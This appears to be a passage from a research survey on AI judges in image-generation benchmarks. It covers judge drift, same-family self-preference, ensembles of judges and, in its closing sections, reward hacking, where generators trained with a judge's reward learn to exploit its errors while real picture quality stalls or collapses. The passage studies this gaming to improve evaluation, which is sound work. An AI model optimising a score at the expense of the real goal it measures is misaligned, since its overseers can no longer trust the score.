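Fixed error rates don't fully explain the scores, though. The same formula gives 75.4 for Qwen-Image and 72.5 for Bagel, about six points below their actual GenEval scores. The detector seems to have made fewer mistakes on these two generators than on Gemini, and this kind of difference can change a ranking. Benchmark developers could catch both problems early by reporting how often a judge rejects correct images from each generator, along with its overall agreement with people.

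### Multimodal judges and their release dates

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether multimodal language models drift. They scored the eight generators' *GenEval 2* pictures with Qwen2-VL (released in August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025), and calculated AUROC separately for each generator.

With VQAScore, each judge agreed well with people on generators older than itself. The two older judges agreed increasingly poorly with people on newer generators, but Qwen3-VL could not be tested for this decline because it came out after all eight generators. With the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, agreement fell less on newer generators.

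The AUROC figures for the oldest generators are unreliable. People judged only about ten of the 400 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures fully correct, and AUROC compares those ten with the rest.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that Soft-TIFA holds up better because simple questions about single atoms make the judge less sensitive to changes in how pictures look. They did not test this possibility. They also warn that Soft-TIFA may drift in the same way over a longer period.

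The results for rewritten prompts give the idea some support. Rewriting a prompt adds detail to the picture, but the judge still compares the picture with the short original prompt. The table shows AUROC for pictures from original and rewritten prompts.

| Judge | VQAScore, original | VQAScore, rewritten | Soft-TIFA, original | Soft-TIFA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.5 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
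| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.8 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.1 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 88.8 |

With the Qwen judges, VQAScore lost between 3.0 and 5.4 points, while Soft-TIFA lost at most 0.6. Soft-TIFA had no such advantage with GPT-4o. Asking separate questions can't fully explain its smaller losses with the Qwen judges, since plain TIFA also asks separate questions and lost 2.5 points with Qwen2-VL. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten set leaves out the two oldest generators.

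Another explanation is that newer generators make fewer mistakes per picture. *GenEval 2* prompts have 6.5 atoms on average. According to the human labels, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got about 4.3 of them wrong in a typical picture and Gemini about one. VQAScore uses a single question about the whole prompt, so it can easily miss one wrong atom, while Soft-TIFA uses a separate question for each atom. VQAScore would then do worse on better generators even if their pictures looked no different in style. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test VQAScore on pictures from old and new generators that each contain exactly one mistake.

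### Smaller checks on other benchmarks

Other checks have been much smaller, and they don't all point to drift. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) compared four judges with people on 400 pictures, half from Nano Banana 2 and half from Emu3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each agreed with people on 85.4% to 88.4% of the checklist questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than Nano Banana 2, but its results were close enough to the newer judges' that the benchmark uses it to save money. Comparing agreement on the two generators' pictures would have been a better test of drift, since good agreement on one set could hide poor agreement on the other.

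*DefaultShift* (2026) examined generators that developers had modified to run faster. People checked the evaluator's answers on 300 pictures. Its accuracy on colours was 93.3% for the standard generator and 89.5% and 90.7% for two faster ones. The paper finds no evidence that the evaluator got worse, but the 95% interval for the larger difference runs from a 4.6-point improvement to a 12-point decline, so the sample was too small to rule out a serious problem.

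A newer judge isn't automatically better on newer pictures. HPSv3 is a model trained to predict which of two pictures people prefer, and its training data included no pictures from Qwen-Image. *HPSv3++* (2026) tested it on pairs of Qwen-Image pictures:

| Version | Older test set | Qwen-Image, following the text |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, built on Qwen2-VL | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, built on Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.4% |
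| After training on Qwen-Image pictures | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| After a second round with several generators | 86.7% | 88.1% |

Switching to a newer base model made HPSv3 six points worse on the new pictures, but training on such pictures more than made up for the drop. The training and test pictures came from the same generator, though, so the improvement may not carry over to pictures from the next generator.

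In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on pictures from 36 generators. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote all the labels without human annotation. Developers could repeat this training whenever important new generators appear, but the small judges would inherit any errors the large model makes in labeling the new pictures. The small judges also write their own questions for each picture, so they may use different questions to evaluate two generators on the same prompt.

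### Keeping the judge or replacing it

Keeping the same version of a judge makes a benchmark's old and new scores comparable, but the scores may drift away from what people see in the images. Developers can get more accurate scores by switching to a better judge, but then they can't compare them with the published ones. Kamath and colleagues recommend open-weight judges with regular audits and updates. This avoids sudden retirements like GPT-4o's, but scores from before and after each update still aren't comparable.

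Developers can bridge the break by scoring the same stored pictures with both judges. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pictures per generator:

| Generator | Old judge | New judge | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Previous leader | 78 | 84 | +6 |
| New generator | 79 | 90 | +11 |

Without the bridge, a paper might compare the new generator's 90 with the previous leader's published 78 and claim a gain of 12 points. The gain is only one point when measured with the old judge and six with the new one. The two judges' scores can't show which is right, so people need to label a sample of pictures from both generators.

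Bridging only the older generators and applying their average shift to the rest would be a mistake, because the shift can be much larger for newer generators. In the GenEval audit, people scored the two oldest generators an average of 0.35 points higher than GenEval did. Adding 0.35 to Gemini's GenEval score of 75.4 gives about 75.8, but people gave it 93.1.

Developers should also run the old judge twice, as Yu and colleagues did in *KnowVis*, to see how much of the shift comes from variation between runs.

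*VIF-Bench* rescored all its pictures with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight judge that can also be used to score newer generators. Only DreamOmni2 and FLUX.1 Kontext swapped places in the ranking, and they are less than 0.1 points apart under every judge. The benchmark's main results are averages of scores from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, so a new generator's Qwen3-VL scores should be compared with the Qwen3-VL results instead.

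Rescoring takes little computing time if someone has saved the pictures. Abdulrahman and colleagues judged 13,300 pictures in 0.8 hours of processor time on an Nvidia H100, while generating them took 4 to 17 hours, depending on the generator. At that rate, rescoring ten generators would take about 8 hours, and regenerating their pictures would take 40 to 170. A closed judge adds API fees. Bridging from the old judge to a new one is possible only while the old judge is still available.

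Human labels cost more. Having three annotators label 200 pictures from each of three generators would take 1,800 annotations, about a thirteenth of the number in the GenEval audit. If a judge disagrees with people on 15% of pictures, the gap between its score and theirs has a standard error of about 2.7 points on a sample of 200. A sample that size is large enough to detect a gap like Gemini's but not to confirm a two-point lead.

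A sensible compromise is to keep the same judge throughout each numbered version of a benchmark and check a sample of images from every new leading generator by hand. When the judge no longer scores newer generators' images reliably enough, the developers can release a new version with a new judge and publish both judges' scores for the old images.

### New prompts with a fixed judge

Some researchers renew a benchmark's prompts instead. For *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected more than 31,000 prompts from social media posts about OpenAI's 4o Image Gen, then selected 848 text prompts and 710 image-editing tasks for the benchmark. The collection can be repeated for later generators. The new prompts include tasks that older benchmarks lack, such as drawing a receipt with a given total. Renewing the prompts doesn't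 improve the judge, however, and the new tasks may be harder to judge than the old ones.

In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) continuously generate new prompts from about 10¹² possible combinations of subjects, settings and other elements, partly to stop developers from tuning a generator to a known list. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 26 different generator settings on one set of 500 prompts and chose the one with the highest VQAScore. On three new sets of prompts, it ranked 22nd on average.

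Scores from different prompts aren't directly comparable, so the benchmark has generators make pictures from the same new prompts and compares the pictures in pairs. It then updates each generator's rating, much as chess ratings change after a game. A new generator needs about 450 pictures to get a stable rating. The judge remains fixed, and the paper acknowledges that the results still depend on it. A generator that is no longer available can't make pictures from the new prompts, so its rating can't be updated.

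*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 very difficult prompts, written after GenEval scores had risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the dedicated image generators, met all the requirements in only 23.9% of its scored tasks. For many of the hard questions, the evaluation first marks the evidence in the picture, for instance by drawing a box around each die, and a program then counts the boxes. If the marking fails repeatedly, the benchmark does not score that generator on the task.

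Leaving out tasks where marking fails avoids some unreliable verdicts, but it can also hide a generator's failures, because marking can fail when the generator draws unreadable text or the wrong objects. Suppose a generator passes 20 of 100 tasks, fails 60 and has 20 left out. It scores 25% on the remaining 80 tasks, but would score 20% on all 100 if the missing tasks were all failures. A second generator that passes 23 of 100 tasks, with none left out, would rank below it.

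## Judges and image generators from the same family

Several companies make both judges and image generators. In *UEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with text and pictures together, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers of two Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5. If Gemini scores Google's outputs higher than their quality warrants, a bias called same-family preference, the ranking is unfair to other companies' models.

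A benchmark's judge may come from the same developer as one of the image generators it scores, which can directly favour one generator over another. The same model may also write the questions and answer them, regardless of which generator made the image. This mainly risks hiding mistakes, because a model that misreads a prompt when writing the questions may misread it again when answering them. *MDMR-Bench* has both kinds of overlap, since Gemini 3 Pro writes the checklists, answers them, and scores two Google generators.

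### The likelihood account

Most research on self-preference concerns text, and the leading explanation involves perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens in a text higher probabilities. It is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested rated low-perplexity answers more highly, whoever had written them. This would explain how a judge could favour its own writing without recognising it.

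*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models with 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. All four families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This effect shrank by 61% once the analysis controlled for how likely each answer was under the judge model. Likelihood therefore seems to explain much of the effect, though the analysis is only correlational.

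A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so these effects are easy to overestimate. Awuni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between one common measure of family preference and the quality of each family's answers. They avoided this problem by comparing different judges' scores for the same answers.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. After correction for the quality of the writing and each judge's general habits, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). But all five models strongly preferred some model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Replacing one of these judges with another would therefore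 hardly have changed the result. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

Checklists don't necessarily prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models graded medical answers against lists of criteria, Google's Gemma judges overestimated other Gemma models, while Meta's Llama judges showed no strong preference for their family. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Most questions in image benchmarks, such as "is there a motorcycle?", are of this kind.

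### Why pictures may be different

A judge in an image benchmark normally takes a picture as input and calculates the probability of an answer, such as "yes", rather than the probability of the picture itself. The generator may also be a separate model with different parameters, even when its name suggests otherwise. There is therefore no obvious reason for a picture from Nano Banana Pro to be familiar to a Gemini judge in the way that the judge's own sentences are.

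The separation is less clear for models that generate both text and images. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) had no access to GPT-4o itself, but inferred from its images that it probably produces a plan for each image token by token, then renders it with a diffusion component, which turns noise into a picture. If they're right, GPT-4o may use some of the same internal representations to judge images and to generate them, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the two overlap.

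A judge could also favour its family's pictures for reasons unrelated to likelihood. If one developer's models all confuse violas with violins, the generator could draw a violin when a prompt asks for a viola, and the judge could accept it. A generator may also use its developer's language model to expand prompts, which could add details that the judge scores highly. And developers can use a judge to train a generator, which would teach the generator to score well with that judge in particular.

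### Twelve models that judge one another's captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with models that accept pictures, in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. They had 12 models each write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, 54,000 captions in total. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written reference captions for comparison and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores.

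The Philautia-Eval method, named after the Greek word for self-love, starts with a table of average scores, with one row for each model that wrote captions and one column for each judge. It then standardises each column by subtracting the judge's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes differences in how strict the judges are and how widely they spread their scores. Standardising each row in the same way then removes differences in caption quality. The resulting scores show whether a judge rates a model's captions relatively higher than the other judges do.

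Here is an invented example with three models. Each cell gives the average score, followed by the value after both steps.

| Captions from | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.90 → −1.41 | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| Model B | 0.60 → 0.00 | 0.95 → 1.22 | 0.60 → −1.22 |
| Model C | 0.50 → −0.71 | 0.85 → −0.71 | 0.70 → 1.41 |

The self-preference scores, on the diagonal, are 0.71, 1.22 and 1.41. Model C ranked its own captions only second, but it has the highest score because both other judges ranked them last.

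In the real data, all 12 models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without the reference captions. If a coin toss decided the sign of each score, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | With reference captions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
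| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

Gemini's preference for its own captions looks almost five times as strong as GPT-4o's when the judge has reference answers, but less than twice as strong when it doesn't. The comparison without references is probably the better guide, because image benchmarks usually don't give the judge a reference answer.

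The scores also don't measure how many points a judge adds to its own captions. With 12 judges, the highest possible score is √11, or about 3.3, however large the bias. A judge that rates its own captions only slightly higher than the other judges do still gets a high score if the others agree closely. One unusual judge can also distort a row of scores. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so far below the other judges that Qwen2.5-VL's preference for its own captions looked smaller. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's score rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

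Models from different companies sometimes favoured one another too. Four models from different developers tended to do this, and all four use versions of Alibaba's Qwen as their underlying language model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other strongly, but Koyama and colleagues couldn't identify why. A judge from another company may therefore not be independent.

But the judges in this study scored written captions of photographs, not generated images, so the likelihood account could apply in full. Koyama and colleagues warn that the results don't directly show the same bias in visual question answering, the task most judges in image benchmarks perform.

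In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. It then gave this caption a perfect score, while most of the other judges scored it below their average. Gemini may have favored its own wording, or, more simply, it may have made the same visual mistake twice. A repeated mistake would matter less for generated pictures, because the judge hasn't described them beforehand.

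### Combining several judges

Koyama and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by combining the scores of several judges in an ensemble. They selected the judges one at a time and weighted their scores with a simple formula fitted to human ratings. The table gives the self-preference score without references and the agreement with people on two sets of captions, measured by Kendall's tau times 100.

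| Judges | Self-preference | Nebula captions | Flickr8k-Expert captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 3.03 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| With Eagle2-9B added | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| With LLaVA-OneVision-7B added | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| With DeepSeek-VL2 added | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

The paper favours the ensemble of five judges because its score of 0.15 is closest to zero. The ensemble of three seems more useful for a benchmark, because it removed more than half of GPT-4o's self-preference and agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on both sets. Going from three judges to five lowered agreement on Flickr8k-Expert by 3.7 points. Even the best ensemble improved on GPT-4o by only about one point, so most of GPT-4o's disagreement with people must have had causes other than self-preference.

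An ensemble of judges reduces family bias mainly by diluting it. If one of five equally weighted judges adds 10 points to its own family's outputs, their average score rises by two points. With two such judges from the same family on a panel of three, it rises by almost seven. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of judges changed the winner in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons, relative to a panel balanced across families.

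Combining judges can't remove a bias that all of them share. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the two lenient judges came from different model families, and a Qwen judge four times the size of the original was lenient in the same way. Averaging the three would have produced much the same mistakes.

### Explanations with diagrams

The clearest sign of favouritism between Google's and OpenAI's models comes from *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks language models to explain school mathematics and science problems with text and diagrams. The models write code that draws the diagrams, rather than generating images directly. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scores the results on eight criteria, four for the text and four for the diagrams.

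To check for self-preference, Bi and colleagues had GPT-5 score the explanations of 20 problems again:

| Explanations from | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 88.8% | 79.6% | −9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 81.8% | +20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4% | 72.8% | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67.8% | 74.6% | +6.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 81.2% | 78.8% | −2.4 |

Gemini ranked GPT-5 last, while GPT-5 ranked itself first. A single number can summarise the effect:

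family difference = change for OpenAI's outputs − change for Google's outputs

The family difference here is 20.6 − (−9.2), or 29.8 points. Subtracting one change from the other cancels any overall difference in strictness between the judges. If each judge added a fixed bonus to its own family's outputs and the judges were otherwise alike, the family difference would be the sum of the two bonuses.

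However, GPT-5 used a much narrower range of scores, so it scored weak explanations higher and strong ones lower than Gemini did, including those from the three models unrelated to either judge. The scores for those three models lie almost exactly on a straight line, on which GPT-5's score is about 52 plus a third of Gemini's. On that line, GPT-5 would give Gemini's explanations 81.4% and its own 72.2%, but it actually gave them 79.6% and 81.8%. By this estimate, the narrower range explains about 18 of the 29.8 points, and favouritism could account for the other 11.

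Bi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's self-preference is less than half of GPT-5's. The estimate also points to a larger bias in GPT-5, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a line fitted to three models and a sample of only 20 problems. This comparison has no human scores to show which judge was right about GPT-5's explanations. Since much of each explanation is text, the likelihood account may explain the bias that remains. The paper compares the judges only by the overall scores they gave each model, so it's unclear whether the favouritism affected the text, the diagrams or both.

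### The same calculation for generated pictures

*MDMR-Bench* allows the same comparison for pictures, because Zheng and colleagues published two rankings based on the same pictures and checklists, one with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge and the other with GPT-5.4.

| Generator | Developer | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.18 | −3.92 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.41 | −2.79 |
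| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.37 | −2.43 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.15 | −2.35 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 78.8 | 74.73 | −4.07 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 77.8 | 75.54 | −2.26 |

Google's generators scored 3.4 points lower on average when the judge changed from Gemini to GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's scored 2.4 points lower. The family difference is therefore about one point, compared with 29.8 in *EduIllustrate*. Gemini gave both pairs of generators the same average, 83.15, while GPT-5.4 scored OpenAI's pair one point higher than Google's.

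A difference of one point is well within ordinary variation. The losses of the two Seedream generators, which belong to neither family, differ by 1.8 points, and four open-weight generators lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points. If the changes for Google's and OpenAI's generators vary as much as they do for these six, the family difference has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 4 points. This rules out favouritism on the scale seen in *EduIllustrate*, but not a bias of three points, which is nearly as large as GPT-Image-2's lead over Nano Banana Pro when Gemini is the judge.

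The five parts of the checklist give a more mixed picture. The table shows the average change for each pair of generators.

| Part of the checklist | Google | OpenAI | Seedream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | −3.2 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Consistency with the references | −8.1 | −4.2 | −7.0 |
| Composition | +2.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Avoiding unrequested changes | −7.6 | −4.3 | −6.7 |
| Image quality | +2.6 | +2.4 | +2.9 |

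Google's generators lost over three points more than OpenAI's on consistency and unrequested changes, as expected if the judges favoured their own families. But the Seedream generators lost nearly as much as Google's, and OpenAI's losses were smaller mostly because of GPT-Image-1.5, which already had low scores on both parts. The pattern reversed on composition, where GPT-5.4 raised Google's scores and lowered OpenAI's average.

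Zheng and colleagues conclude that the link between judge and generator has a limited effect and that differences in quality matter much more. The figures support this for the developer loop. They don't test the question loop, since Gemini wrote the checklists for both rankings. GPT-5.4 gave lower scores overall, which could be because it was stricter or because Gemini's questions were easier for Gemini itself. If Gemini's checklists tend to cover things that Google's generators do well, both rankings would include that advantage. The checklist audit wouldn't have detected this, because it looked for invalid questions.

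The reference pictures are another possible source of favouritism. About 29% of them are synthetic, made with Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, so some generators worked from pictures made by a model in their own family. Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing real references with Nano Banana Pro pictures in 100 cases. Nano Banana Pro's score rose by 0.43 points and Seedream 5.0's by 0.23, so Nano Banana Pro's advantage from using its own pictures was negligible.

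The benchmark's human labels cover pictures from Nano Banana Pro, so Zheng and colleagues could also use them to check whether Gemini passes more of that generator's faults than those of the other three generators in the human study. But none of the four comes from OpenAI, so the labels can't show whether GPT-5.4 favours OpenAI's pictures.

### Other tests on pictures

The study of added rain, snow and other conditions, *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, looked for favouritism directly. It reports none, and suggests that Gemini may even be self-critical, because Gemini accepted fewer of Google's pictures than the three judges did on average. But Gemini was stricter with everyone:

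| Pictures edited by | Accepted by Claude and GPT-4o | Accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 99.7% | 85.0% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 74.4% | 23.7 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 97.5% | 62.5% | 35.0 |
| Flux Kontext | 74.8% | 38.1% | 36.7 |

Google's pictures lost less than OpenAI's and more than Alibaba's, so the figures show neither self-criticism nor clear favouritism. Claude and GPT-4o accepted nearly everything from the top three methods, so their scores could show little difference in quality.

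The study's evidence on GPT-4o is inconsistent. One table gives GPT-4o's acceptance rate for OpenAI's pictures as about 86%, close to the average of all three judges. Another gives the combined rate for Claude and GPT-4o as 97.5%, but even if Claude had accepted every picture, the average of the two would be only about 93%. However, the ranking stayed the same when the researchers left out every judge's scores for its own company's pictures.

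Two benchmarks discussed earlier also provide some evidence against strong favouritism. In *VIF-Bench*, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 a slightly lower average score than Gemini did. On Chinese prompts, the *Qwen-Image-Bench* judge, built on an Alibaba model, ranked Alibaba's Qwen Image 2512 four places lower than human experts did. Each result covers only one generator, and the judges may have differed for other reasons, but a strong family bias should have pushed both results the other way.

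GPT-4o judging its own pictures is the case that most needs a test. This can happen on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as its judge. *UniGame* (2025) describes WISE as 1,000 prompts that require world knowledge, with images scored for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's pictures scored 0.80 on WISE, while those of the next best generator, FLUX.1-dev, scored 0.50. On Reason-Edit, an image-editing benchmark that they also scored with a GPT model, GPT-4o got 0.929 and the best earlier method got 0.572.

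GPT-4o's lead was much smaller on GenEval, which uses an object detector instead of a language model. It scored 0.84, and HiDream-I1 scored 0.83. If GPT-4o favoured its own pictures, its lead would shrink like this, but it would also shrink without bias. WISE requires knowledge of the world, which GPT-4o has and many older generators lack, while GenEval mostly tests simple objects, colours and positions. GenEval's detector also penalises newer generators. Yan and colleagues give no scores from a second judge, so their results can't separate a real advantage from favouritism. A lead of 0.30 is probably too large to come from favouritism alone, but part of it could.

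### One model that writes and answers the questions

The question loop has received less attention. In *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) built an evaluation system around it, using a single open-weight model to avoid running several. The table shows how the scores correlate with human ratings on 160 TIFA prompts.

| Question writer and judge | Spearman's rho |
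|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B for both | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.2-11B for both | 0.608 |
| Molmo-7B for both | 0.590 |
| PaLM 2 and PaLI (DSG) | 0.571 |
| GPT-3 and InstructBLIP (TIFA) | 0.460 |

The question loop evidently doesn't ruin an evaluation, since all three single models did better than the older pairs. But the single models are also newer and better at answering questions about pictures, so the table doesn't show whether the loop itself helps or harms. A model might do well because it asks only about things it can see, which would raise its accuracy but leave gaps in its list of questions. Having each model also answer the other two's questions would have shown whether a model agrees better with people on its own questions or on another model's.

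The two loops can also combine. Suppose the prompt is "a bat on a bench", and one family's language models take the bat to be an animal. The question writer then writes the question "is the animal on the bench?" A generator from the same family draws the animal and passes, while another generator draws a baseball bat and fails. A judge from a different company wouldn't help, because it would correctly answer that the second picture shows no animal. The fault is in the question, and finding it would require comparing the question list with one from a different writer.

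### A design that separates the loops

To measure each loop, researchers would need to vary the generator, the judge and the question writer independently. Every judge would answer every writer's questions about the same pictures. They could then fit this model to the average scores:

score = μ + generator + judge + writer + α·[generator and judge related] + β·[judge and writer related] + δ·[generator and writer related] + error

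Each bracket is 1 if the two models in it come from the same family and 0 otherwise. The first terms account for generator quality, judge strictness and question difficulty. α represents the developer loop, and β represents the question loop. The last term, δ, represents the problem in the bat example, where the questions favour a generator from the question writer's family.

A positive β would raise every generator's score equally, so it wouldn't change the ranking, but it could make the generators look better than they are. Checking this would require people to answer a sample of the same questions. If judges agree with people equally often on their own questions and on others', having judges answer their own questions probably does no harm. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference in text using three other language models as the reference, which is much cheaper than using people.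 But that reference would miss any preference that all the models share, such as the one for GPT-4's product descriptions.

The study would also need more than two families. Żatuchin tested for self-preference by reassigning which judge counts as each model's own and checking how often this produced an effect at least as large as the real one. With five models there are 120 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120. With two families there are only two assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. Neither *EduIllustrate* nor *MDMR-Bench* could therefore show a significant family effect on this test from Google's and OpenAI's models alone.

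Adding models helps detect self-preference more than adding trials does. In Żatuchin's calculations for text, a study with five models and 200 trials per pairing had a 66% chance of detecting a five-point self-preference. Raising the number of trials to 3,000 increased the chance to 85%, while using eight models with the original 200 trials increased it to 86%. The exact figures may differ for pictures, but adding models should still help more, because judges score particular generators differently for many reasons besides family, and more pictures won't average those differences out.

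For example, researchers could have two generators from each of four families make one picture for each of the same 200 prompts, giving 1,600 pictures. With four question writers and four judges, each picture would be evaluated 16 times, for a total of 25,600 evaluations. If each question writer's list had seven questions, people answering all four lists for 200 of the pictures would make 5,600 decisions, slightly fewer than the *MDMR-Bench* human study collected.

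*MDMR-Bench* could provide a first result with much less work. Zheng and colleagues already have both judges' scores on the checklists Gemini wrote. If GPT-5.4 wrote a second set of checklists for a few hundred cases and both judges answered them, the four sets of scores would show whether each judge is more lenient with its own questions, and whether Google's generators score higher on Gemini's checklists than on GPT-5.4's.

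## Judges that also train the image generator

Developers also use judges to train image generators. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains its generator on scores from four multimodal models, one of which uses a checklist much like those in benchmarks. If the same judge or a closely related model then evaluates the finished generator, this overlap can inflate scores far more than same-family preference does, because the generator has been trained to produce pictures that the judge scores highly.

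### How a generator learns a judge's errors

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds:

1. The generator makes several pictures for the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each picture. This score is called the reward.
3. The training program adjusts the generator to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely and pictures like the low-scoring ones less likely.

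None of these steps checks whether the judge was right. Suppose the prompt asks for three dogs, and the judge misses a fourth dog when it is half hidden. The table shows what could happen to 100 pictures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Three dogs | 60 | 75 |
| A fourth dog that the judge overlooks | 10 | 25 |
| A wrong number that the judge notices | 30 | 0 |
| Judge's score | 70 | 100 |
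| Correct score | 60 | 75 |

The score rises by 30 points, but only 15 more pictures are correct. If hiding a dog were much easier to learn than counting, all 30 rejected pictures could become pictures with a hidden fourth dog, and the score would still reach 100 even though no more pictures were correct.

A common version of the method, called GRPO, makes small errors more harmful. It compares each reward with the others for the same prompt:

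advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The best picture has an advantage of 1.41 whether the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 or 0.899, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.901, so a meaningless difference of 0.001 affects the generator as much as a real one. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a training run in which the reward kept rising while picture quality began to collapse after about 160 steps, with severely oversaturated colours, and attributes the collapse to this effect. Training on comparisons between pictures instead of separate scores avoided the collapse.

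### Rewards that rise without better pictures

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a small open-weight generator, with several rewards and tracked its scores on other measures. One reward, ORM, came from a multimodal model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The ORM score rose steadily, but scores for aesthetics and human preference fell and VQAScore did not consistently improve. A reward based on human preferences raised aesthetic scores, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Combining a preference reward with an object detector helped only partly.

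Pictures from all these runs often had distorted objects or duplicated limbs. To find out why the rewards hadn't prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, in which one picture had such a fault and the other didn't. Eight existing reward models preferred the picture without the fault between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. ORM gave both pictures the same score in 149 of the pairs. Checking one of these reward models with another would therefore have missed most of these faults.

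A separate benchmark, WISE, didn't clearly expose the problem either. Its realism score rose from 0.355 to 0.452 after training on the preference reward alone, although Hong and colleagues describe that generator's pictures as oversaturated and unrealistic. Adding a reward that penalised visual faults raised the score further, to 0.576. The score ranked the better generator higher, but judged by the score alone, the flawed training would have looked successful.

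Training on a reward can also produce a real improvement that is much narrower than the score suggests. Abdulrahman and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium whose developers had used GenEval's object detector as the reward:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, official detector (pictures with everything right) | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| GenEval, Qwen judge (statements met) | 86.6 | 96.1 |
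| Seven other benchmarks with explicit prompts, Qwen judge | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Five reasoning benchmarks, Qwen judge | 37.7 | 36.3 |

The generator also showed a large gain on GenEval when Qwen was the judge, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting the detector's errors. But the generator improved only slightly on the other explicit prompts and got slightly worse at reasoning. Using a second judge on GenEval alone would not have revealed these weaker results, because the limitation was in the prompts.

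### Human checks of a trained generator

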